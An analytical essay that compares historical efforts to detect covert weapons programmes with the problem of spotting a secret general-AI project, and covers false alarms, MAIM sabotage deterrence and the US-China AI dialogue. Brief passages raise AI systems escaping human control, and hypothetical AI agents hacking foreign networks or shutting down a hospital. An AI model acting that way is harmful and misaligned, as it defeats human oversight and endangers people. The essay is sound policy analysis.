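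Analysts in 2002 were so suspicious partly because they were afraid of repeating an earlier mistake. In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they learned that the programme was far larger and more advanced than they had thought.

Even the Energy Department, which had correctly rejected the tubes as the main piece of evidence, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Several weak signs persuaded it, including attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq wanted uranium from Africa. The magnets and machines were dual-use, and the reports about uranium from Niger were based on forged documents.

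International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In March 2003, two years after the first intelligence reports and about two weeks before the war, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) summarises the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report, which concluded that the information the agencies already had pointed to rockets. The committee also said that the CIA had wrongly claimed the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, and had given misleading accounts of tests on similar tubes. In its first finding, reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), the presidential commission blamed poor technical analysis by people who didn't know enough about the weapons involved.

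After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, could question the engineers and read their files. It found ordinary reasons for the tight tolerances. The rockets were inaccurate and senior officials wanted quick results, so the engineers tightened the specifications in the hope that this would help, or to protect themselves from blame. They demanded precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones from Iraqi factories. Lawful organisations can make odd purchases like this when their staff are frightened, rushed or poorly managed, though an analyst might reasonably have been suspicious, because a rational rocket programme wouldn't pay for quality it didn't need.

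### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that worked on vaccines and other medical products, and also on biological weapons. The Soviet government set it up in 1973–74, soon after signing an international convention that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it employed about 30,000 people. Its institutes studied how to turn plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases into weapons.

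An outside observer could have explained most of what Biopreparat had as part of a pharmaceutical business. Vaccine makers grow large amounts of bacteria in steel tanks, keep animals for experiments, employ microbiologists, and guard their dangerous strains. Some of Biopreparat's medical work was real, so an observer could have correctly concluded that it made vaccines and still missed the weapons.

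In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so the meat explanation was plausible to outsiders, and some American scientists accepted it. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line. People who bought bad meat would have been scattered across the city, so the map was strong evidence of a leak. It came more than 13 years after the outbreak, but even an earlier answer would have revealed little about Biopreparat, the weapons programme hidden in civilian institutes, because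 the laboratory belonged to the army.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to Paris, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Western governments had long suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but by most accounts Pasechnik gave them their first detailed picture of how large the programme was and how Biopreparat concealed it.

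Pasechnik also gave foreign experts information about where to look. In January 1991, British and American teams visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing germs as airborne sprays, which a vaccine maker would have little reason to build on that scale. Their hosts said the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Alibek moved to the United States that year and supplied many more details. Pasechnik's defection was the turning point, but the visits and later confessions made his account much harder to dismiss.

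### What separated the lawful from the prohibited

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Competing explanations | Evidence that fitted both | Evidence that separated them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Sea | Nuclear test or earthquake | Activity at a nearby test site | Location and, less certainly, the shape of the waves | Days for most seismologists, over two months for the American government |
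| Kumchang-ri | Plutonium site or other underground facility | Tunnels, dams, guards, a construction crew from Yongbyon | Measurements inside the tunnels | Nine months from the press reports, ten years from the first photographs |
| Aluminium tubes | Centrifuges or rockets | Strong alloy, tight tolerances, foreign purchases | The match with known rocket tubes, missing centrifuge parts, inspections | Two years to the IAEA's finding |
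| Biopreparat | Weapons or medical work | Steel tanks, microbiologists, dangerous strains, secrecy | A senior defector, then visits | About 15 years to the defection |

Physical evidence worked best when analysts knew in detail what both a weapons programme and the innocent alternative would look like. Seismologists could compare the new waves with records of a 1990 explosion, and the visitors to Kumchang-ri knew how much room a Yongbyon-type reactor needs. For the tubes, the most important comparison was with an ordinary rocket. An agency that employs only experts on the prohibited programme may therefore overlook the best evidence. A search for covert general-AI efforts would also need people who know how trading firms and drug companies work.

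General suspicion of a country was a poor guide to particular cases. North Korea, Iraq and the Soviet Union had all deceived other governments about weapons, so it was reasonable to watch them closely. But the same suspicion would have applied to every tunnel and shipment, so it couldn't help distinguish those used for weapons from the rest. It therefore failed Heuer's test of whether evidence fits one explanation better than another.

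Dual-use purchases were only slightly better evidence, but they had some value. A single kind of tube had two plausible uses, whereas a centrifuge programme would have needed a whole set of parts that together had few other uses. North Korea's large orders for centrifuge materials were more informative for this reason. Even so, purchases show what a buyer could build more clearly than what it wants.

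In the late 1980s, many analysts took a possible North Korean plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel as a sign that the country wanted bombs. Froscher points out that the fuel's metal coating corrodes in storage ponds, so North Korea would have had to process the fuel even for a purely civilian programme. The plant gave the country the means to make a weapon, but was only weak evidence that it had decided to make one.

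Insiders have a mixed record too. Pasechnik was truthful and very well placed, but almost everything American agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his stories matched what they already believed.

Access to sites had the best record of the four kinds of evidence, because inspectors could measure tunnels, examine rocket production and see the spray chambers. It took time and bargaining, and it worked only when the inspected country allowed it. The teams also knew which sites to visit, and nothing in these cases suggests that inspectors could have found Biopreparat by visiting Soviet drug factories at random.

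These four cases are also an unusual sample, because each ended with a public answer. The record omits programmes that nobody ever found, and it probably includes too few routine successes. For example, Froscher mentions that the United States learned early of nuclear weapons efforts in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s and quickly stopped them. The failures above therefore can't be used to estimate how often such searches fail.

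### Where the comparison with general AI fails

The most important difference is that general AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium. Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can analyse. In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples at Yongbyon and, with American help, found that the samples didn't match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. A state that wants ten bombs also needs roughly ten times as much of this material as it does for one. A training run produces a file of numbers, which would leave no trace in dust from the building, and the owner could copy the file to run the model in ten places.

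General AI work also produces no equivalent of the seismic waves from a nuclear test. More than 10,000 seismic stations record earthquakes for research, and Russia could not stop the waves from reaching them. Richards and Kim concluded that the network could detect shocks down to magnitude 3 near the Russian test site, equivalent to an explosion of about a twentieth of a kiloton in solid rock. Earthquakes and bombs also move rock in different ways, which helps seismologists tell them apart. The nearest equivalent for AI is the regular power swing of a large training run, but researchers have not tested detectors for it away from the site, and a bank's training run could look the same as a secret project's.

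Measuring a building would also reveal much less in a search for a covert general-AI project. The inspectors at Kumchang-ri could rule out a plutonium reactor because a reactor needs a particular kind of space. Almost any building with enough power and cooling can hold 300 AI chips, and the same chips can serve a drug company one month and a general-AI project the next. North Korea could not have changed the shape of the tunnels much in the two months between agreeing to the visit and receiving the inspectors, but a laboratory could move its trained model out in an afternoon. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

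AI chips also have far more civilian uses than centrifuge tubes. Few countries run centrifuge plants, and a buyer of precise tubes for them can expect questions. The Energy Department could list the plausible uses of Iraq's tubes and compare them one by one. Businesses all over the world use AI chips, for more purposes than an analyst could list. Even if an analyst could rule out weather forecasting, fraud detection and drug design at a given site, many other ordinary explanations would remain.

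The weapons analysts also had an agreed description of what was prohibited, set out in treaties, the Agreed Framework and United Nations resolutions. Inspectors could compare what they found with those rules. For example, they could check whether a mountain hall had room for a Yongbyon-type reactor. No comparable rule exists for general AI, and people don't agree on what would count as having it, so even experts with full access to a model might disagree about whether it was general.

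Biopreparat is probably the closest of the four cases to a covert general-AI effort. It had a real civilian business, its equipment had many lawful uses, and its purpose was much easier to learn from a senior employee than from satellite images. A general-AI effort inside a company that also sells ordinary AI services would be hard to detect for the same reasons. Biological weapons are somewhat easier to recognise, because a state has to test how germs spread through the air and find a way to deliver them, and both require special equipment. A general-AI project might test its models for abilities that an ordinary product doesn't need, but it could do so on the chips it already has.

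The Soviet case also offers only limited reassurance that an insider would expose a covert AI effort. Biopreparat had thousands of employees and ran for about 15 years before one of its directors defected with the full story. If a dozen researchers in an office building developed general AI within two years, an intelligence service would have far fewer potential sources and much less time to find one.

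## Whether false alarms or missed projects do more harm

An intelligence service that fears missing another covert weapons program like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat will act on weaker evidence than one that fears ruining an innocent drug company. Two officials can therefore agree on what every photograph and power reading shows and still disagree about what to do next.

### How suspicion can create the project it fears

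People who worry most about false alarms point out that a mistaken suspicion can come true. Suppose the United States wrongly concludes that China is hiding a general-AI project, and responds by putting more money into its own laboratories, making their work secret and cutting off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials, who had no secret project before, now see a rival rushing to build general AI in secret and have a good reason to start one. The American analysts who eventually find that project will believe their original conclusion was correct.

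The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if nobody wants a conflict. Jervis compared it to hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but will chase a rabbit if he expects another hunter to do so.

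The table gives made-up payoffs for one of two states that can either hold back from general AI or race for it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If q is the probability that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 4 × (1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 3 × (1 − q) + 2 × q, or 3 − q. Holding back is better when q is below one third, so a state that puts q at 20 per cent will hold back. If a false alarm raises q to 40 per cent, the state will race, the rival will notice and race too, and both will get 2 instead of 4.

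If being caught unprepared is a catastrophe worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold for racing drops from 33 per cent to about 8 per cent. A government that is more afraid of missing a project can therefore be drawn into a race by a weaker false alarm.

This reasoning applies only if both sides would rather hold back together than win. A government that wants to race whatever its rival does would race even without a false alarm. President Trump may hold that view. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence".

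Jervis thought the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can tell, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening its neighbours, and it gets early warning when a neighbour buys something more threatening. Otherwise, it has no way to show that it is peaceful. Jervis considered the dilemma most dangerous when attacking is easier and the two kinds of preparation look alike.

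General AI might create a severe security dilemma. A cluster of chips for drug research looks like a cluster for a secret project, so a government that holds back has trouble convincing others that it is doing so. If the first state to succeed also gains a lasting advantage, every state has a reason to start early. If others could catch up within months, starting early would matter less and the dilemma would be milder.

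The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, takes the milder view. It puts the American lead at two or three months and says no single threshold in AI would confer a permanent advantage. It also argues that Washington mistakes a competitive commercial industry for a centrally planned threat. The Chinese developer MiniMax, for example, earns about 70 per cent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also an opinion piece, says that in 2021 and 2022 American concern shifted from misuse of advanced AI generally to the prospect of China getting general AI first. Beijing's aims are in dispute, though Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that general AI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

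Commercial revenue is only weak evidence that any one company has no covert program, since Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organization, also made real medicines. But it suggests that a government that treats every Chinese AI investment as part of a secret plan will usually be wrong.

### Why a single miss could matter more

Others think a government can recover from a false alarm but may not recover from missing a real project. If a rival develops general AI in secret and uses it to speed up its own research, its lead could grow faster than others can catch up. Diplomats can apologise for an unfair accusation, but they might have nothing to bargain with once a rival has a decisive lead.

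Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, give the example of missile submarines, which deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service for decades. They would face sensors far beyond anything their designers had expected, and some of the submarines would face them before their first patrol.

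At that speed, even the two or three months in the Cipher Brief article would matter. A rival that kept a tenfold advantage in research for three months would do two and a half years of work. Pruet and colleagues cite other authors who have argued that small early leads could become decisive in this way.

Pruet and colleagues work at OpenAI, which benefits when governments take frontier AI seriously. They offer the submarine example as an illustration, not a forecast. A good counterargument comes from their interview with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who told them that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. A tenfold theoretical advance would not help find a submarine until somebody had built, tested and deployed the sensors, and rivals might notice that work.

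Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is similarly cautious. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building general AI would not automatically let either country dominate the other. The country that built it would first have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and sometimes it might fail. That delay would give the other side time to respond, so missing a covert project might be serious without being final.

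The American atomic bomb project shows how hard it is to judge, even afterwards, whether acting on a suspicion was right. The United States began the project largely because physicists feared a German one. By late 1944, an Allied team in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the suspicion was mistaken. But German scientists had discovered fission, and few people would say that the American government should have waited for proof in 1941.

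In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis connected the two positions to two ideas about rivals. One is that the rival is mainly afraid, so reassurance helps and threats make it more dangerous, and the other is that it is determined to expand, so firmness helps and reassurance encourages it. People tend to cite the years before 1914 in support of the first idea and the 1930s in support of the second. Using either policy on the wrong kind of rival will make things worse, and a government hiding a general-AI project could be afraid, ambitious or both.

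### Why reassurance is so hard to arrange

An innocent state could settle the dispute by letting its rival inspect its work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why this often fails, using two features of a technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

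States can agree most easily to limit a technology whose military uses are obvious and which is separate from the rest of the economy. Long-range missiles in silos are a fairly good example, because satellites can count them without inspectors entering a factory. Uranium enrichment is harder to limit, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors have to go inside the plants, but few sites enrich uranium, so they see little of the rest of the economy.

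An AI project's purpose seems hard to identify from outside and hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. Inspectors would have to examine data and code, and the same building might hold bank records, trade secrets and military plans. A check thorough enough to settle the question could therefore reveal more than a state would accept, leaving only checks that could reveal too little. The difficulty probably grows as more businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI. The confidential software that Baker and colleagues propose would reduce what inspectors see, but both sides would have to trust it.

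Vaynman and Volpe contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors, Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, expect the race to intensify as the technology gets closer. If it does, governments will be least willing to let outsiders inspect their work just when they most want reassurance about one another.

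### The Tallinn line

In the early 1960s, American satellites photographed a new kind of defensive missile site near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Similar sites soon appeared across the north-western Soviet Union. American analysts had to decide whether the system was meant to shoot down aircraft or ballistic missiles. If it could stop missiles, it might weaken the American threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

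The system's location fitted either a missile defence or an air defence, because American bombers and missiles would come from roughly the same direction. Its missiles were large and apparently meant for great heights. The United States had already cancelled plans for a fleet of very fast high-flying bombers, so some analysts saw little reason for the Soviet Union to spend so much on defending against them. Military intelligence agencies tended to suspect a missile defence. The CIA leaned toward an air defence, partly because the radars seemed poorly suited to tracking warheads. By the late 1960s, most analysts had accepted the CIA's view. The system is now better known as the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile.

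Meanwhile, the United States had been developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A defence that has to hit every warhead is much easier to overwhelm if each missile carries three. New weapons take years to develop, so officials planned for a Soviet defence stronger than the one they thought most likely. The uncertainty about Tallinn strengthened the case for MIRVs.

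American MIRVs entered service in 1970. By the mid-1970s, 550 Minuteman missiles carried three warheads each and could attack 1,650 targets instead of 550. The Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs, some on very large missiles. One missile could now threaten several enemy missiles in their silos, which made striking first more attractive in a crisis. American officials worried about that threat for much of the following decade.

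The United States would quite possibly have built MIRVs even if nobody had ever photographed Tallinn, though critics of the arms race soon used it as an example of a false alarm with enormous consequences. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) describes a programme with many sources of support. Engineers had been working on ways to release several objects from one rocket, the Air Force and Navy wanted to cover more targets, and extra warheads cost less than extra missiles. The Soviet Union was also building a real missile defence around Moscow.

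The timing also supports Greenwood. Analysts had mostly corrected the error before the first MIRVs entered service, and a 1972 treaty limited missile defences to very low numbers, but the United States kept adding warheads. By then, the programme had contractors, military users and other justifications. This is a reason to doubt that a government can always correct a false alarm later, because new information about the rival may not be enough to stop a project that the alarm helped to start.

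### Acting on one soil sample

A false alarm can do damage much faster. On 20 August 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and killed more than 200 people. American officials believed the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to VX, a nerve agent.

The main physical evidence was soil that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. The agency said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Outside experts questioned whether one sample could support that conclusion, and a chemist working for the factory's owner later found no trace of EMPTA there. American officials also hadn't known who owned the factory. They froze the owner's assets after the strike and released them the following year when he sued.

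The missiles killed a night watchman and destroyed one of Sudan's main sources of medicine. Some writers have blamed the loss for thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, but these figures are guesses, because nobody counted how many patients went without drugs. The American officials responsible kept defending their decision. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001, noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

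Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had based his argument on the harm a miss could do. According to the commission, he asked what the government would say if it spared the factory and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. That was a fair question, but it did not justify bombing in particular, because the government could have collected more soil or watched the factory for longer. The commission also found that two groups of officials who thought they had independent evidence of a nerve agent were probably relying on the same report.

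The 9/11 Commission thought that doubts about the Al-Shifa evidence, along with other criticism of the strikes, probably made officials more reluctant to use force against bin Laden later. An intelligence service that acts on weak evidence and is wrong may therefore find it harder to persuade ministers when it has strong evidence.

### Scientists under suspicion

False alarms can also harm individuals. In November 2018, the US Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic spying and theft of technology for China. Some of the people it prosecuted were real offenders, such as Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted of trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. But prosecutors also charged university researchers for allegedly failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding, often without accusing them of passing on any secrets.

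A 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then. The other three-quarters can't all be counted as false alarms, because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad, beyond the reach of American courts.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the best-known academic defendant. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021 and accused him of hiding Chinese connections when he applied for a Department of Energy grant. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge. They had learned that the department had not required him to disclose those connections and would have funded him anyway, which investigators could have found out by asking the department before the arrest.

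The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its review found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but the department accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States. Of these, 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as researchers there, and 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

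An older case suggests that a country can lose a valuable scientist by acting on an unproven suspicion. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, the American government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. It kept him under restrictions for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of ballistic missiles. The government never proved its case. Qian might eventually have gone home anyway, but he had applied for American citizenship before this treatment began.

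A search for covert general-AI efforts could easily repeat these mistakes. A service tracking thousands of AI researchers would be watching mostly innocent people, many of whom would have worked or studied in the rival country or have family there. Those connections make them easy to suspect, but also the most likely to hear about a hidden project. If they expect to be arrested over a form, they will be less willing to talk.

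### Deterring a project by threatening to break it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes using the fear of a missed project to restrain states. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance if it saw one, because the rival might otherwise win control over everyone or lose control of its own system, and either outcome would threaten the state's survival.

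"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on the rival project. It could then covertly damage a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres' power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings. If every government expects this, none should gain by trying to race ahead. The paper argues that this standoff already exists to some degree. It recommends that states make the standoff more stable by stating their limits clearly, building data centres away from cities and accepting some inspections.

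A threat to attack forbidden AI projects can prevent one only if the rival believes it will be safe without one. A company that trains an ordinary chatbot has to be confident that nobody will bomb it by mistake. If ordinary work is just as likely to be attacked as a forbidden project, the threat no longer discourages the project, and states have a strong reason to hide all their AI work.

The main objection, which Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states can count chips and data centres but may learn little from them about a breakthrough in algorithms. Progress might also come too quickly for a rival to notice in time, or happen in many small places at once. A state could therefore miss the project it most wanted to stop, or attack one that posed no such threat. Intensive spying to reduce those errors would create tension,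 because the target can't easily tell whether a foreign hacker is checking for a dangerous project, stealing its models or preparing an attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge. A leading project has many employees, depends on large amounts of hardware, and usually has much weaker security than a nuclear programme, so a capable intelligence service could read its messages or recruit an insider. They also want states to concentrate on a more specific danger, an attempt to have AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves with little human involvement. They think the alternatives to deterrence also have serious problems.

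The reply is fairly convincing for a well-known company with thousands of staff, but much less so for a dozen loyal researchers nobody has identified, because an intelligence service can't read their messages until it knows who they are. The narrower limit helps in principle, but from outside, chips running AI systems that do research would look much like chips running any other finished model.

Covert sabotage could also cause false alarms on the other side. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. A government that expects sabotage may mistake failures like these for an attack by a rival and retaliate.

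Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, a secret project could be a disaster for the state that runs it as well as for its rivals. That strengthens the case for detecting it, but it also gives both sides an interest in checks that don't involve sabotage.

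### A report that looked like a threat

In August 2026, *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears*, a machine-written summary on an OECD website, stated that "US officials" were warning of extreme measures, including military action, to stop China from getting general AI first. It cites no source for this. The claim very probably came from Stokes's CNAS report of 27 August, which matches it in date and subject. Stokes is a former Obama administration official and doesn't speak for the current government.

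The report recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene against a Chinese general-AI project. It also recommends talks with China, better tracking of the inputs to general AI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage on sabotage in which Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option.

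Stokes also said at an online event that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify such measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. It makes sense to settle this before a crisis, when nobody is under pressure to act. According to the same report, general AI might not arrive as a single event that outsiders can observe. Exercises would therefore have to include players who never become sure, and some exercises would have to be ones in which China has no project.

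The coverage could itself cause a false alarm. A Chinese analyst who read only the TechRadar headline or the OECD summary might conclude that Washington was preparing to bomb data centres. The sensible response would be to move the most valuable work somewhere hidden. American analysts who saw signs of the move in satellite images might then take it as evidence of a covert effort.

### Cheaper ways to be wrong

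A government can reduce the harm of both errors by starting with steps that do little damage if the suspicion is false. Asking a private question is one of the least damaging. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a confidential body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss compliance with their first agreements on nuclear arms. Each side could raise a suspicion there without making a public accusation.

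One of the American questions concerned the SA-5, the air defence system first seen near Tallinn. The 1972 treaty banned both sides from testing air defences against ballistic missiles. In the mid-1970s, American analysts noticed that an SA-5 radar seemed to be tracking Soviet missiles during tests. The Soviet side said the radar was there for safety and measurement, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised the matter. In another case, the Americans thought new Soviet silos might be for extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch control centres, and later evidence supported this. The Soviet Union, in turn, complained about covers over American silos, and the United States eventually removed them.

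Questions worked less well when the suspicion was correct and the project was important. The Soviet Union spent years defending a large radar near Krasnoyarsk before admitting in 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Asking about a real covert effort would also warn its managers, who might then hide it better. An intelligence service may want to learn what it can quietly before asking, and it has to phrase the question so that it doesn't expose a source.

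If the answer is unsatisfactory, a government can escalate in stages. It might watch the site more closely, ask for a visit, tighten its own security, and restrict exports to one company before considering anything that would damage the project. Tightening security is particularly useful because it protects against theft whether or not the suspicion is true, and it threatens nobody directly. But a sudden order to make all research secret could look like the start of a race.

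Visits can settle some questions, but they are hard to obtain. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member state at short notice. The host can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which partly solves the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. No state is publicly known to have demanded such an inspection. Governments may be reluctant to accuse another state and find nothing, or to invite a similar demand.

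Even 12 hours' notice would give a site time to remove a model or delete files, but not to remove 145,000 chips, replace a year of records, or teach a dozen researchers a convincing false history. Short-notice visits would therefore work best at large sites and when combined with interviews. At the office building, an invitation for the next morning might still be informative, since a trading firm could show years of price data more easily than a secret project could invent them.

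### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have recently begun to create a forum where they might raise such questions. Their presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The first official dialogue followed in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

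The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces an American statement promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and a Chinese one promising it "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports, but the Chinese statement uses "AI". China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks but insisted that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

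US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on a speech in which he said he wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and warn each other of serious incidents. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A false alarm about a covert effort would be a misunderstanding, but neither government has said publicly that the dialogue covers such false alarms.

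The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with more immediate trouble. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger a warning. Chan gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both have visible effects, whereas a dozen researchers working quietly in an office building don't cause an incident until it may be too late. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. If a government were hiding a project inside a company, that company would presumably not report anything.

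The channel could still help indirectly. If technical staff from both sides talk regularly, they will learn what is ordinary practice in the other country, so an odd purchase may seem less alarming, and they would know whom to ask about it. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

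Military contacts between the two countries offer a partial model. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 for their annual review of how their ships and aircraft had followed agreed rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those rules concern events that both crews can see. Even then, contact sometimes fails when it is needed most. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

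On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule may slow a covert effort that needs a lot of compute. It could also make the effort harder to notice, because a Chinese company that switches from renting chips abroad to using domestic ones no longer leaves records with a foreign data centre operator.

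Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not restrict a secret project to develop AI.

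The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. There seems to be no public account of whether it took place. Preparations were going through the same channels as the trade talks, so disputes over other issues could disrupt the dialogue. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20 per cent tariff on China. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.
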